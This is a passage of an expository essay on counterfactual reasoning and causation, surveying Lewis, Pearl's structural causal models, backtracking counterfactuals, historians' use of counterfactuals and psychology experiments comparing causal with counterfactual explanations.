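World 4 fails on the first point. World 2 fails on the second, because two worlds that obey the same deterministic laws are either always exactly alike or never exactly alike. If Nixon had decided differently without a miracle, all of history would have been at least slightly different, and we would know far too little to say what else would have been true. World 3 is like world 1 until the button is pressed, but it contains an extra miracle and gains only an approximate match afterwards.

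Nothing in this ranking refers to past or future. According to Lewis, the difference between past and future comes from the many traces that events leave. Nixon leaves a fingerprint, the click is on tape, light carries the image of his finger out of the window, and the wire is slightly warmer. One small miracle can make a world depart from ours, but the two can match exactly again only if a great many miracles remove all the traces. Lewis thought this asymmetry was a contingent feature of worlds like ours.

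Lewis regretted that he could not connect this with the best-known physical difference between past and future, the increase over time of entropy, which is roughly a measure of disorder. Elga argues in *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence* that the connection causes trouble, because irreversible processes show that Lewis's analysis fails to produce the difference between past and future in many ordinary cases. If a small miracle could bring a world with a different past into exact agreement with ours, the ranking would favour that world as much as world 1, and the past would no longer be fixed.

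Lewis also acknowledges that he found the ranking by starting from counterfactuals that people accept and looking for a kind of similarity that would make them true. The ranking therefore describes the ordinary reading, but gives no independent reason to prefer it.

Even this reading changes the past slightly. Suppose that at a certain moment a match is lying still, a foot away from the matchbox. If someone had struck it at that moment, it would have had to start moving towards the box earlier. Lewis therefore allows a short transition before the supposed event, and says there may be no fact about exactly how it would have gone.

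### Interventions in place of miracles

Pearl thought that Lewis's miracles were elusive and replaced them with what he called "principled minisurgeries" on a set of equations. The equations belong to a structural causal model, which has three parts:

- Background variables, whose values depend on factors outside the model.
- The variables whose values the model accounts for.
- One equation for each of these variables, giving its value in terms of its direct causes and the background variables.

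Once the background variables have values, the equations determine everything else. The equations are the model's causal laws, so the dilemma becomes a choice between changing an equation and changing a background variable.

An intervention sets a variable from outside by replacing its equation with the chosen value. The variable then no longer depends on its usual causes, which keep their values, while its effects change according to the remaining equations.

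Von Kügelgen and colleagues use this model:

X = U_X

Y = X + U_Y

Z = X + Y + U_Z

The three U terms are background variables, each standing for whatever else affects X, Y or Z. X causes Y, and both X and Y directly cause Z. Someone observes X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, and asks what would have happened if Y had been 3. Pearl's method has three steps.

1. Abduction: work out the background conditions from the observations. Since X is 1, U_X is 1. Since Y is 2 and X contributes 1, U_Y is 1. Since Z is 2 while X and Y add up to 3, U_Z is −1.
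2. Action: replace the equation for Y with Y = 3, and leave the others alone.
3. Prediction: solve the new equations with the old background conditions. X is still 1, and Z is 1 + 3 − 1 = 3.

So X would have stayed the same because it is a cause of Y, and Z would have been 1 higher because it is an effect of Y. If the observer had seen only X and Y, the first step would have left U_Z unknown, and the best guess for Z would have been 1 + 3 = 4 plus the average value of U_Z.

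This question about Y is easy to confuse with two others. Suppose the three background variables vary independently from case to case, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Question | X | Z |
|---|---|---|
| In a new case, someone observes that Y is 3. What are X and Z? | 1.5 on average | 4.5 on average |
| In a new case, someone sets Y to 3. What are X and Z? | 0 on average | 3 on average |
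| In the case where X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, what if someone had set Y to 3? | 1 | 3 |

Observing that Y is 3 is evidence that X is high, since X contributes to Y, but setting Y to 3 provides no evidence about X. The counterfactual question also involves setting Y, but in a case whose background conditions the observer has already worked out, so its answer is certain. Pearl describes these three kinds of question as rungs on a ladder of causation, each needing more data or stronger assumptions than the one below.

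### Changing the background conditions

In a backtracking counterfactual, the equations stay and the background conditions change. The abduction step is the same as before: U_X is 1, U_Y is 1 and U_Z is −1. But now Y can be 3 only if X + U_Y = 3, so X or U_Y, or both, must have been higher. Three ways of doing this are:

| What changes | U_X | U_Y | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only U_Y | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 + 3 − 1 = 3 |
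| Only U_X | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 + 3 − 1 = 4 |
| Both equally | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 + 3 − 1 = 3.5 |

Changing U_Y alone gives the same values of X and Z as Pearl's method. If X changes too, Z increases both through Y and directly because of X. There are infinitely many other solutions, since any value of U_X works with a suitable value of U_Y, and U_Z could also change.

To choose among them, von Kügelgen and colleagues add a "backtracking conditional". For each set of actual background conditions, it gives the probability of every set of supposed ones, usually with higher probabilities for those closer to the actual set. It serves the same purpose as Lewis's ranking of worlds. Their method also has three steps.

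1. Consider every pairing of actual with supposed background conditions, and give each pair a probability, which is the probability of the actual conditions multiplied by that of the supposed conditions given the actual ones. Discard pairs that conflict with the observations or with the antecedent, and rescale the rest so that they add up to 1.
2. For each set of supposed conditions, add up the probabilities of the pairs that contain it.
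3. Use the original equations to work out what follows from each set of supposed conditions.

In the example, the observations leave only one possible set of actual conditions, so step 2 has nothing to add up. The answer depends on how readily each background variable changes. Suppose that each supposed value follows a normal distribution centred on the actual value, and let r be the variance for U_X divided by the variance for U_Y. Then the most probable values are

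X = 1 + r/(1 + r) and Z = 3 + r/(1 + r).

| r | Meaning | X | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | U_X changes less readily than U_Y | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | Both change equally readily | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | U_X changes more readily than U_Y | 1.8 | 3.8 |

As r approaches 0, the answer approaches Pearl's, with X = 1 and Z = 3. As r grows without limit, it approaches X = 2 and Z = 4. These are the most probable values, and the method also gives probabilities for nearby values.

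The modeller could also ignore what actually happened and give each set of supposed conditions its ordinary probability. This is the same as asking what to expect in a new case after observing that Y is 3. On average, X is then 1.5 and Z is 4.5. Z is higher than in the table because this method ignores the evidence that U_Z was −1.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues list reasonable requirements for a backtracking conditional, such as that the actual background conditions should be the most probable supposed ones. But these requirements do not determine r, and observing X, Y and Z in one case cannot determine it either. Someone who asks what Z would have been therefore needs a view about how Y would have come to be 3. That view is sometimes easy to reach. In the firing squad, the only alternative consistent with the model's laws is that nobody gave an order and nobody shot.

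Some suppositions, such as "If A had not shot but B had", cannot hold without violating the model's equations, because both riflemen follow the same signal. Interventions can handle this case by breaking the link between the signal and A. Von Kügelgen and colleagues sketch a way to combine interventions with backtracking. They give each variable a switch that either leaves its equation in force or overrides it with a chosen value, and they let the backtracking conditional cover the switches as well as the background conditions. The modeller can then specify how much more likely a jammed rifle is than a court that gave no order. Pearl's counterfactuals are the special case in which the background conditions must stay the same and the switches override exactly the variables in the antecedent.

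### What backtracking cannot distinguish

Backtracking counterfactuals depend on a model's equations only through their solutions, the values that all the variables take for each setting of the background conditions. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that two models with the same variables, the same probabilities for the background conditions and the same solutions give the same probability to every backtracking counterfactual, whichever backtracking conditional is chosen, as long as both models use the same one.

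Their example has two variables, X and Y, and a background variable, U. In one model, U determines X, and X determines Y. In another, U determines Y, and Y determines X. In a third, U determines both directly. In all three, X and Y are equal to U. Suppose U is 0, so X and Y are 0 as well.

| Model | If X had been 1, by backtracking | If someone had set X to 1 | If someone had set Y to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
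| X causes Y | Y would have been 1 | Y would have been 1 | X would have been 0 |
| Y causes X | Y would have been 1 | Y would have been 0 | X would have been 1 |
| U causes both | Y would have been 1 | Y would have been 0 | X would have been 0 |

Interventions distinguish the three models, while backtracking gives the same answer for all of them. The third model has the same structure as the barometer and the storm. On a backtracking reading, there would have been no storm if the barometer had not fallen, but this would be equally true if barometers controlled the weather.

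The same problem affects the model with X, Y and Z. In that model, Z is X + Y + U_Z, which equals 2U_X + U_Y + U_Z. Suppose that in a second model the three background variables determine Z directly, using the formula 2U_X + U_Y + U_Z, so Y has no effect on it. The two models have the same solutions, so they give the same backtracking answers. Z would have been 3, 4 or 3.5, depending on what changed. But if someone had set Y to 3 in the second model, Z would have stayed at 2. So a backtracking counterfactual does not show that Y makes any difference to Z, even when it gives the same number as Pearl's method.

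Woodward's account gives a strong reason not to treat the backward reading of a counterfactual as a causal explanation of its consequent. On that account, a causal explanation has to show what would happen under an intervention, but a backtracking counterfactual can be true whether the antecedent causes the consequent, the consequent causes the antecedent, or neither causes the other.

A backtracking counterfactual can still be useful to someone who already knows the direction of causation. Someone who knows how firing squads work can infer from "If A had not shot, the court would not have given the order" that the order caused A's shot. The counterfactual therefore contributes to a causal explanation of the shot, which is in the antecedent, rather than of the order. Someone who did not know that orders lead to shots could not tell from the sentence which explained the other.

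### Diagnosis and history

Von Kügelgen and colleagues present backtracking as a complement to interventions, suited to other tasks, and quote Woodward (2021) taking the same view. Woodward considers backtracking counterfactuals appropriate for asking how the past would have had to be different for the present to be different, and important in diagnostic reasoning. Questions about whether one thing causes another need non-backtracking counterfactuals. The two kinds have different truth conditions, so accepting one doesn't require rejecting the other.

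Interventions alone can't account for diagnostic reasoning. Suppose a doctor says of a patient with a fever, "If her temperature had been normal, she would not have had an infection." Lowering her temperature by intervention would leave the infection in place, so on that reading the sentence is false. In general, intervening on an effect doesn't change its causes, so a counterfactual from effect to cause is true on this reading exactly when its consequent is already true. Dehghani, Iliev and Kaufmann make this point in *Causal Explanation and Fact Mutability in Counterfactual Reasoning* to show that reasoning from effects to causes can't proceed by intervention in the strict sense. People seem to use both this reading and one on which a change in an effect implies a change in its causes. Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado, in *Back on track*, found that people's answers to "Would Dan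 have died if Bob hadn't shot?" depended on whether they were also asked what would have caused Bob not to shoot.

History is a harder case, because historians use backtracking counterfactuals to find causes. Max Weber described the method in 1905. To decide whether one event caused a later one, the historian imagines the first event absent and asks whether, given general rules drawn from experience, the later event would still be expected. *Counterfactuals, Thought Experiments, and Singular Causal Analysis in History* (Reiss 2009) examines how historians apply the method to the Greek victory over the Persians at Salamis in 480 BC, the Munich Agreement of 1938, and the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962.

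He found that when historians suppose an event, they ask what would have had to be different for it to happen, and whether that was likely, rather than supposing that a miracle brought it about. Yuen Foong Khong, for instance, asks what would have followed if Britain had confronted Hitler at Munich. He imagines another prime minister in place of Neville Chamberlain, who was too sure of his policy of appeasement to become firm suddenly. Khong finds that Anthony Eden, Duff Cooper and Winston Churchill were all plausible candidates who favoured confrontation.

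Historians sometimes reject a supposition for the same reason. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein dispute the claim that Khrushchev would not have sent missiles to Cuba if Kennedy had shown more resolve beforehand. They argue that Kennedy had no reason to issue a warning then, since he did not suspect that missiles were coming and the elections were months away. Making a warning likely would require changing too much else. Reiss writes that virtually all the historical counterfactuals he has examined backtrack.

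He also explains that going back in time is a problem only because the replaced cause may affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the event under study. If Churchill had been prime minister in 1938, Britain would probably have been better armed, because Chamberlain was partly responsible for the slow pace of rearmament. A stronger military could have changed whether and how war came, whatever Britain said at Munich. "If Britain had confronted Hitler, the war would have gone differently" might therefore be true even if the confrontation itself would have made no difference. In the terms of the three models above, the choice of prime minister is a common cause of the confrontation and the course of the war.

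Weber's method can also miss a real cause when something else would have produced the same effect in its absence, as with Suzy and Billy's rocks. Suppose that, after a defeat at Salamis, the Athenians would have settled in Sicily and Greek culture would have flourished there. The victory would still have led to the rise of the West, even though the West would have risen without it.

Reiss thinks historians are looking for what made a difference, which matters more for their purposes than causation in the philosophers' sense, so he does not conclude that they are mistaken. If Greek culture survived only because Themistocles, the Athenian leader, tricked the Persians into fighting in a narrow strait, then the West's later dominance was not inevitable. If the culture would have survived anyway, we learn little from the trick about how fragile it was. Reiss makes a similar argument about policy.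 If Britain could have confronted Hitler only by rearming first, it does not matter to a policymaker whether the rearmament or the confrontation would have deterred him.

This defence is good as far as it goes, but the argument about policy depends on the antecedent. A government that could take a firm line without rearming would need to know which of the two produces the effect, and a counterfactual that changes both cannot show this. Reiss's historians are better at deciding which suppositions are worth considering. They ask how an event could have come about, so they avoid basing conclusions on a Chamberlain who changes his mind for no reason.

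### Letting a definition of causation include backtracking

The computer scientists Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, have proposed a definition of causation that can allow backtracking or exclude it. They take the simplified definition that Halpern published in 2015 and detach it from structural causal models, so that it applies wherever counterfactuals have a definite meaning, including in Lewis's theory. An event A is a cause of an event B if:

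- A and B both happened.
- There is some true statement C such that, if A had not happened and C had still been true, B would not have happened.
- A contains nothing superfluous, so no weaker statement would serve as well.

The definition leaves open which statements may serve as C, so the modeller has to specify them. Halpern and Pass prove that, with suitable choices, the definition gives the same verdicts as Halpern's earlier one.

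The choice of C and the ranking of worlds determine whether a model allows backtracking. In their version of the rock-throwing story, Suzy's rock reaches a bottle before Billy's, and a single background variable determines which of the children throw. Suppose that in the closest world where Billy does not throw, Suzy does not throw either, perhaps because the two always play together. The bottle is intact in that world, so Billy's throw counts as a cause of the breakage, although his rock never hit the bottle. If C must include the statement that the background variable had its actual value, Suzy still throws when Billy does not, the bottle breaks, and Billy's throw is not a cause. The modeller can also allow limited backtracking by holding fixed only some of the causes of Billy's throw.

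Whether A is a cause also depends, under this definition, on what would have happened instead of A. Bob is in a room with a bomb that he could defuse by entering a 100-digit code, but he runs away and the bomb explodes. Under Halpern's earlier definition, his running away is a cause because he could have done something else that would have prevented the explosion. Under the new definition, with C limited to simple facts about the values of variables, the answer depends on which code Bob would have entered if he had stayed. Running away was a cause if he knew the right code, but not otherwise. Halpern and Pass think this answer is more reasonable for a long code, but that the earlier definition is arguably better for a one-digit code.

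They extend their approach to explanation, which they treat as relative to what a person knows. If someone already knows that Mr Johansson worked for years in asbestos manufacturing, that fact will not explain to them why he has lung cancer. Roughly, an explanation must be at least part of a cause of the outcome in the situations the person considers possible where both the explanation and the outcome hold. It must also be enough to bring about the outcome in every situation they consider possible. Since this definition relies on the definition of causation, a modeller who allows backtracking in causation also allows it in explanation.

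One could therefore define "causal explanation" to include the backward reading of a counterfactual, but this creates a serious problem. Billy's throw is related to the breakage as the barometer's fall is to the storm, so a definition that counts the throw as a cause will also count the barometer's fall as a cause of the storm if the ranking of worlds is similar. Halpern and Pass allow backtracking partly because, they say, people consider it when they judge causes. Woodward reads the psychological evidence differently. In a post on his 2021 book, *Empirical Results concerning Causal Reasoning and Their Philosophical Significance*, he writes that people readily connect causal claims with interventionist counterfactuals and distinguish these from backtracking ones.

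## Experiments comparing "it happened because" with "it would not have happened if"

Psychologists have tested how closely people's causal explanations match their counterfactual ones. Most of the experiments use a short story with a bad ending. Some participants complete a sentence that begins "It happened because", others complete one that begins "It would not have happened if", and others rate how much a particular event caused the ending.

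### Alternatives that strengthen or weaken a cause

A runner with a minor ankle injury takes a legal painkiller, which makes her tired, and she loses her race by milliseconds. *Imaginative Thought* (Byrne, 2026), a review of research on how people imagine alternatives to reality, describes an experiment in which Byrne and McCloy gave people versions of this story. Participants gave the drug a strong role in causing the defeat when a painkiller without the side effect was available, and a weaker role when the only other painkiller had the same side effect.

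In both versions, the runner took the same drug, it had the same effect on her, and she would not have been tired if she had taken no painkiller. People seem to rate the drug as more of a cause when the alternative they have in mind leads to a different result than when it yields a semifactual ("Even if she had taken the other painkiller, she would still have been tired").

Collisions between objects offer a cleaner test, because people can see everything that happens. Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021) showed people clips in which ball A hits ball B, and B then goes through a gate or misses it. Some participants judged whether A caused B to go through or prevented it from doing so. Others judged whether B would have gone through if A had not been there. The two groups' answers matched very closely.

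Their counterfactual simulation model explains the match by removing A from the scene and simulating where B would have gone. It does this many times, adding a small random error to B's path each time to represent people's uncertainty about it. The larger the share of runs in which the outcome changes, the stronger the causal judgement the model predicts. It predicts a strong judgement that A caused B to go through the gate if B would almost certainly have missed without A, and a weak one if B was heading for the gate anyway.

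The researchers also compared pairs of clips in which the balls moved identically, but B would have ended up in a different place in each if A had been absent. An obstacle on B's original path can cause this difference even though B never reaches it. People's causal judgements differed sharply between the two clips, so they cannot have relied only on what they saw happen. In an earlier experiment, published in 2017, Gerstenberg and others tracked people's eyes as they made such judgements and found that they looked along the path B would have taken without A.

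People also use counterfactuals unprompted when they weigh historical causes. Amemiya, Mortenson and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking Structurally*, describe a study that asked adolescents how important Hitler was for the Nazis' rise to power. Of the adolescents, 82 per cent used at least one counterfactual in their answers. Some said that the Nazis would not have taken power without him, while others said he mattered less because someone else could have filled the role.

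None of this shows that counterfactual thinking makes something look like a cause more than thinking about the facts does. *Effect of Counterfactual and Factual Thinking on Causal Judgments* (Mandel, 2003) compares the two. In the first of its three experiments, 192 students recalled a conflict with someone they knew. Half then thought of something that they or the other person could have done differently, and half thought of something that one of them had done that led to the conflict. All of them rated how far the person whose behavior they had considered had caused the conflict, could have prevented it, was to blame for it and had control over it, on a scale from −3 to +3. The average of the four ratings did not differ reliably between the two groups. Among the 69 students whose conflict was at most a month old, thinking about the facts produced higher ratings.

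The second experiment, with 96 students, added a group that was not told to think about anyone's part in the event. Among students who judged another person's role, those who did either kind of thinking gave higher ratings than those in the new group, and the two kinds had nearly the same effect. In the third experiment, 160 students read about a car crash involving a Mr Jones and thought either about what he could have done or about what he did. The reported statistics imply a difference of about 0.2 points between these two groups on the seven-point scale. An experiment of this size cannot rule out a true difference of up to about 0.6, so it could have missed a modest effect.

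Mandel's explanation is that the two kinds of thought mean almost the same thing. "If only I hadn't left work late, I would have avoided the accident" conveys much the same thing as "Given that I left work late, I was caught in the accident." Both draw attention to leaving late, which raises the rating. This is compatible with the results for the runner and the balls. In those experiments, the researchers changed which alternatives the situation offered, whereas Mandel kept the situation the same and changed how people thought about it.

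### Where the two explanations come apart

A man drives home from work by a route he does not usually take, and a drunk driver swerves into him. People tend to name the drunk driver as the cause of the crash, but when asked how it could have turned out differently, they tend to say that it would not have happened if the man had taken his usual route.

Mandel and Lehman (1996), in *Counterfactual Thinking and Ascriptions of Cause and Preventability*, reported three studies with scenarios of this kind. The events that people mentally undid overlapped more with those they thought could have prevented the outcome than with those they thought had caused it. In one study, varying how easily readers could imagine an event happening differently changed their counterfactuals but had no reliable effect on their causal judgements, the opposite of what happened with the painkillers.

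In a story that Deighan and Byrne used in 2025, a friend can win chocolates by doing a multiplication sum in her head within 30 seconds. One of two sealed envelopes holds an easy sum, such as 7 × 3, and the other a hard one, such as 67 × 83. She picks envelope A, gets the hard sum and fails. Participants completed the friend's best explanation of what happened. After "It wouldn't have happened if", they mostly wrote that she had chosen the other envelope. After "It happened because", they mentioned things outside her control as often as things within it: she had only 30 seconds, she had no pen and paper, or she was bad at mathematics.

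The friend could not have known which envelope held the easy sum, so choosing the other one would not have been a better decision, even though it would have turned out well. In counterfactual explanations, people favour actions that someone could have taken, even when that person had no reason to take them.

The wording of the task may produce this result, since asking how things could have been different invites people to look for a choice. To avoid this problem, McEleney and Byrne (2006), in *Spontaneous counterfactual thoughts and causal explanations*, did not ask for either kind of explanation. In their first experiment, 248 students imagined moving to a new town and trying to make friends, then wrote a diary entry about how it had gone. The story ended well or badly, the ending was expected or unexpected, and the events leading to it were either within the writer's control or outside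 it. The researchers counted the explanations in the diaries.

The students wrote 402 causal thoughts, or 1.62 each, and 197 counterfactual ones, or 0.79 each. They wrote about three times as many counterfactuals after a bad outcome as after a good one, and about twice as many when the events were controllable. Controllability had almost no effect on the number of causal thoughts, which rose when the outcome was unexpected.

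The two-to-one ratio is therefore an average over very different situations. When the move had gone badly and the students had been in control of events, they wrote 121 causal thoughts and 105 counterfactual ones, a difference too small to be reliable. People seem to think in both ways about equally often after a bad result that they might have avoided.

The contents differed as well:

| What the thought was about | Causal thoughts | Counterfactual thoughts |
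|---|---|---|
| The writer's character, effort or general conduct | 24% | 14% |
| Luck, opportunities or other people | 26% | 0% |
| A particular event that hindered making friends, such as missing a party | 14% | 68% |
| A particular event that helped, such as going to a staff dinner | 33% | 3% |
| Something else | 4% | 15% |

Part of this contrast probably arises because more of the counterfactual thoughts concerned bad outcomes: about three quarters, compared with fewer than three fifths of the causal ones. A missed party explains a failure to make friends better than it explains a success. But the difference in outcomes cannot explain the row on luck and other people. Half of the students' causal thoughts cited general factors that might affect their social life anywhere, while most of their counterfactuals changed one event in the story.

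### What people choose to undo

Controllability is one of several features that make people likely to think "if only" about an event. *The Bidirectional Relation Between Counterfactual Thinking and Closeness, Controllability, and Exceptionality* (Xie and Beck, 2022) reviews the evidence. In one well-known story, a man stops for a drink and is also held up by a flock of sheep on the road. He gets home to find that his wife has just died of a heart attack. When people imagine how he might have saved her, they mostly imagine him skipping the drink rather than the road being clear of sheep.

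People also prefer to imagine changing an unusual event into a normal one. In one version of Kahneman and Tversky's 1982 car crash story, the driver leaves at an unusual time by his usual route. In another, he leaves at the usual time by an unusual route. Readers tend to undo whichever was unusual, the time or the route. Closeness matters too, since people attribute more "if only" thoughts to a traveller who misses a flight by five minutes than to one who misses it by an hour.

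The preference for undoing unusual events may depend on people being asked for counterfactuals. McEleney and Byrne's second experiment used the diary method again and described the events as either normal or exceptional for the writer. People's spontaneous counterfactuals focused on normal events as often as on exceptional ones.

One explanation for the focus on controllable events is that counterfactuals help people do better next time. *Counterfactual Thinking*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, traces this functional theory to Roese and Olson in 1995. A footballer who thinks "If I had aimed more to the left, I would have scored" has learned something useful for the next match. The envelope case fits this theory badly. The friend learns nothing useful from thinking she should have picked B, since next time the easy sum may be in A.

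Listeners seem to know which events speakers tend to undo in counterfactuals, and they draw conclusions from this. Xie and Beck gave people stories in which a character either expressed a counterfactual thought about a mishap or commented on what had happened. In experiments with 49 and 120 participants, readers more often inferred that the character with the counterfactual thought had experienced the controllable event, or the exceptional one. "If you had taken the other road, you would have been fine" therefore suggests that the choice of road was up to the listener, although the sentence does not state this. This can mislead when the speaker has chosen the antecedent for another reason, as a program explaining a loan decision may do.

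### Two possibilities at once

Byrne's explanation of these findings starts from how people understand counterfactuals. She holds that people build mental models, which are simple representations of possible situations, and that a counterfactual makes them build two from the outset, one of the supposed situation and one of the situation the sentence presupposes to be actual.

An experiment with eye-tracking cameras supports this. Participants heard a story in which Michael goes to a flower shop and his sister tells him that if the shop had had roses, it would have had lilies. Meanwhile, they saw four pictures on a screen: roses and lilies, roses and lilies crossed out, carnations and poppies, and carnations and poppies crossed out. The cameras recorded where they were looking every 50 milliseconds.

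When participants heard the "if" part, they tended to keep their eyes on the roses and lilies. As they heard the rest, they shifted their gaze within a few hundred milliseconds to the crossed-out roses and lilies, and then looked back and forth between the two pictures. Other participants, who heard "if there are roses then there are lilies", tended to look only at the intact roses and lilies.

People's inferences show a similar pattern. Those told "If Abi had pressed the button, the machine would have stopped", and then that the machine did not stop, readily conclude that Abi did not press the button. They draw this conclusion less often when the first statement is the plain conditional "If Abi pressed the button, the machine stopped", even though it follows equally well. Byrne's explanation is that the counterfactual has already brought to mind a situation with no press and no stop.

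Mandel objected to this kind of comparison in 2003, before the flower-shop study. "If there are roses" leaves open whether the shop has any, while "if there had been roses" strongly implies that it has none. People may think of the actual situation because they can infer it from the second sentence, not because counterfactuals have a special mental form. A fairer comparison would use a factual sentence that leaves no doubt, such as one beginning "Given that". The objection weakens the inference that factual statements in general, including causal explanations, bring only one situation to mind, but it does not affect the finding that a counterfactual brings two.

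### Rival accounts of the difference

Byrne explains why "because" and "if" answers differ by proposing that people think about several possibilities. On her account, someone who hears about the envelopes imagines what happened and also several ways the friend might have won, with more time, with a pen and paper, or by choosing the other envelope. People draw on these possibilities for both kinds of explanation but use different cues to select from them. For a causal explanation, they look for a strong cause that goes along with the outcome, and factors such as simplicity and likelihood may guide them. For a counterfactual explanation, they look for whatever is easiest to replace, such as envelope A, which has an obvious replacement in the other envelope.

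Her account predicts that the two kinds of answer agree when the strongest cause is also the easiest thing to change, and differ otherwise. It also predicts that making an alternative easier to imagine can strengthen a causal judgement, as with the runner.

Mandel thinks that a causal judgement concerns what was enough to produce the outcome, while a counterfactual judgement concerns what would have been enough to prevent it. In support, he cites a study he did with Lehman in which people defined "cause" in their own words. Nearly all of them said something like "if the cause is present, the effect will occur", and a small minority added that without the cause the effect would not occur.

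He also describes an experiment about a man involved in organised crime who is poisoned and then dies in an unrelated car crash. Participants regarded the crash as the main cause of death, even though the poison would have killed him anyway, and the poisoning as the next most important. This is a case of pre-emption, like the two rocks thrown at the window. When asked to undo the death, participants most often removed the man's involvement in organised crime, though they did not consider that involvement a good causal explanation.

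Mandel's account predicts that changing how easily people can imagine an alternative will affect their "if" answers but not their causal judgements. Mandel and Lehman's results with the crash story fit this prediction, but the painkiller results did not. This may be because the painkiller story offered only one candidate cause, so readers who found the alternative striking had nothing else to blame. The crash story includes a drunk driver whose role is so obvious that how easily readers can imagine another route may matter little to their causal judgements.

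In *When Possibility Informs Reality*, Mandel and Barbara Spellman allow that counterfactual judgements may influence causal ones. They suggest that imagining alternatives may change people's beliefs about how probable those alternatives were, and so their beliefs about whether the supposed cause and the effect go together. A supporter who dwells on the other painkiller may come to think that the runner would very probably have won with it, and therefore blame the drug she took more.

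Causal pluralists instead hold that people identify some causes by asking what made a difference, and others by perceiving a force or a mechanism. The drunk driver physically rams the other car, while the route home exerts no force on anything, so on this view people naturally call the driver the cause.

The envelopes are a problem for this explanation because people readily say that a multiplication failed "because" of the short time limit or the lack of a pen, though neither transmits any force. The colliding balls are a greater problem. People would be most likely to judge causes by force alone when one ball hits another, but their judgements depended on where the second ball would otherwise have gone.

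Pluralists can point to cases of double prevention, in which one event stops something that would have stopped the outcome. For example, a woman bumps into a man who is about to catch a falling vase, and the vase smashes. She made a difference to the vase without transmitting any force to it. Thanawala and Erb reported in 2024 that the order of events affects people's causal judgements in such cases. According to *A counterfactual explanation for recency effects in double prevention scenarios*, a commentary on their work, a counterfactual model reproduces all the qualitative effects of order if one assumes that people more readily imagine alternatives to recent events. That assumption agrees with other research on which events people mentally undo. The model's result removes one reason to adopt pluralism but does not rule it out.

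### One model for both judgements

A stronger test of whether people use the same possibilities for both judgements is to collect both from the same people and see whether one model can predict them. Rehder, Zheng and colleagues did this with 47 students in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*. The students learned that, in mice, hormone A usually produces hormone B, and that hormones B and C can each produce hormone D. They then made judgements about individual mice, such as how likely a mouse would have been to have A if it had lacked B, and how far they agreed that it had D because it had A.

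Lucas and Kemp proposed one of the leading models in 2015, and Quillien and Lucas extended it. The model assumes that people imagine situations that are a compromise between what actually happened and what normally happens. In the researchers' example, cooking bacon sets off a smoke detector, which annoys the neighbours.

1. Work out the background conditions. Before anything happens, the chance that bacon smoke would reach the detector is 0.67. Once the bacon, the alarm and the annoyance have all occurred, that chance rises to 0.91.
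2. Mix the two figures. If people give equal weight to the normal and the actual situation, they imagine possibilities in which the chance is about 0.79.
3. Use the imagined possibilities for both judgements. For a counterfactual, look at those in which the alarm stays silent, and see how often the neighbours are still annoyed. For a causal judgement, calculate how strongly the supposed cause and the annoyance go together across all the possibilities.

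Applying the same procedure to the other background conditions, we find that the neighbours would have been annoyed in about 24 per cent of cases without the alarm. The causal score is 0.59 for the alarm and 0.33 for the bacon, which scores lower because it affects the neighbours only through the alarm, and each uncertain step weakens the connection.

This model and a new variant each correlated at about 0.95 with the students' average judgements, both counterfactual and causal. For individual students, the average correlation fell to 0.73 for causal judgements and 0.64 for counterfactual ones. A simpler model that ignores what actually happened to the mouse best described about a fifth of the students. The results show that a single set of imagined possibilities can produce both kinds of judgement, as Byrne supposes, but not that everyone reasons this way. The experiment also did not reproduce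 the conditions in which the two judgements diverge most, because the students chose among abstract hormones with no obvious choice to regret.

Even if people's causal and counterfactual judgements matched perfectly, that would not settle which kind of reasoning depends on the other. Jiménez-Leal, who criticises Mandel's theory and reports experimental evidence against it, argues that counterfactual thinking depends on how we represent causes, a view similar to Kment's.

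Research on children gives this view some support. Hoerl and colleagues describe work in which children aged five to seven could tell from the timing of events how the parts of a device affected one another. When asked what would happen to the other parts after an intervention on one of them, the same children often gave answers that did not fit the structure they had chosen. Some researchers think that parts of counterfactual reasoning do not develop fully until the age of ten or twelve, and nobody claims this about causal understanding. It is therefore hard to argue that every causal judgement requires full counterfactual reasoning. A defender of that claim could reply that young children reason with counterfactuals implicitly before they can put them into words, but this makes the theory harder to test.

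### Selection and kind

People name one thing as the cause of the car crash and another in the counterfactual, but the crash depended on both. It would not have happened if the drunk driver had stayed in his lane, or if the man had taken his usual road. On Lewis's account both belong to the crash's causal history, and on Woodward's an intervention on either would have prevented it. The difference in what people name is therefore not good evidence against counting counterfactual explanations of events as causal.

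Lewis expected explainers to give only part of an event's causal history, and the experiments show that the words "because" and "if" prompt people to pick different parts. The different answers can both be causes of the event.

Cases in which people refuse to call the antecedent a cause at all are more serious. Mandel quotes an example from Spellman in which a motorist speeds for a while, slows down, and minutes later hits a child crossing the street. Without the speeding, the motorist would not have been there at that moment, and the child would have crossed safely. Yet we do not regard the speeding as a true cause of the accident. The same is true of the organised crime that people mentally removed to save the poisoned man.

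Either the ordinary notion of a cause is narrower than the philosophers' notion, or these are causes that hardly anyone would bother to mention. Ratings of how good a causal explanation is cannot show which is true, because people would give low ratings to both an irrelevant cause and a non-cause. A better test would ask people whether they accept a statement such as "The speeding was one of the causes", and then whether the speeding was worth mentioning. Even if people rejected the statement, a philosopher could answer that the theory is meant to improve on ordinary usage, as theories of heat improved on the ordinary notion of warmth.

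The experiments bear more directly on the claim that people decide what caused an outcome by asking whether it would have happened without the supposed cause. Hoerl and colleagues separate this claim about thinking from the philosophical one, since a theory of what makes a causal statement true need not describe how people reach it. The experiments with colliding balls show that people do reason this way in at least some cases, but the case of the poisoned man shows that a simple test of this kind cannot be the whole method.

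## Experiments on reasoning from causes to effects and from effects to causes

Psychologists have tested whether people asked to suppose an event reason forward to its effects or backtrack and revise its causes. People do both, and they backtrack more when the event follows reliably from its causes, when the question suggests no other reason for the event, and when they have just answered a question about those causes.

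Many of the experiments use a machine with four components. Component A makes B and C operate, and B and C can each make D operate. The connections never fail, and all four are operating. Would D have operated if B had not?

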